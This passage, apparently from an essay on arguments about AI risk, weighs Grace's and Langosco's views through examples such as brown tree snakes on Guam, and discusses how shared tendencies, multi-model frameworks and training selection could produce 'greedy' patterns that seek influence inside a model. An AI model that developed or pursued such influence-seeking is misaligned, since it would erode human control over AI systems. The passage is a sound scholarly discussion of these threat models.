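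Grace's argument fits the table in one important respect, because none of the processes in it involved a search for new ways to do harm. The snakes on Guam did not look for ways to reach Hawaii, and nothing in the 1987 crash worked against the measures that calmed it. This is probably a large part of why people could often contain these processes. But the snakes destroyed most of Guam's forest birds without any drive to control the island. The absence of such a drive removes one reason to expect a catastrophe, though it does not limit the harm. Grace needs only the first point for her argument, since she is looking for gaps in the usual case for AI risk.

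Langosco's view explains Guam better, because the snakes had a great influence on animals that couldn't defend themselves. But influence is hard to measure in advance. Five muskrats in Bohemia would not have seemed influential in 1905. None of the six cases involved influence directed at the final outcome in the way that people direct their efforts at building a road.

Many small actions that can offset each other also need some common direction to have influence. Suppose a million agents each push a price up or down by one unit. If they choose at random, the typical net push is about 1,000 units. If 51 per cent push down and 49 per cent push up, the net push is 20,000 units down. A slight shared tendency outweighs the random variation, and that tendency can come from a headline or a common training error as easily as from a goal.

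Organisation can also give a group a common direction. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) suggests that a company's internal rules may allow many people to pursue a goal more coherently than any of them could alone. If so, he writes, AI developers might do better to build frameworks in which many models work together than to make each model more powerful. Such a framework could make a group of inconsistent models more useful, but it could also give them the combined influence that worries Langosco.

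Selection might even produce the drive that Grace's pseudo-agents lack. *What failure looks like* argues that training, like a competitive economy or an ecosystem, can produce "greedy" patterns that try to expand their own influence and may eventually dominate a system. Such a pattern might persist inside a model that is inconsistent about almost everything else. Grace's argument would then give little reassurance about that model, because the pattern could seek influence even though the model as a whole had no stable goal.
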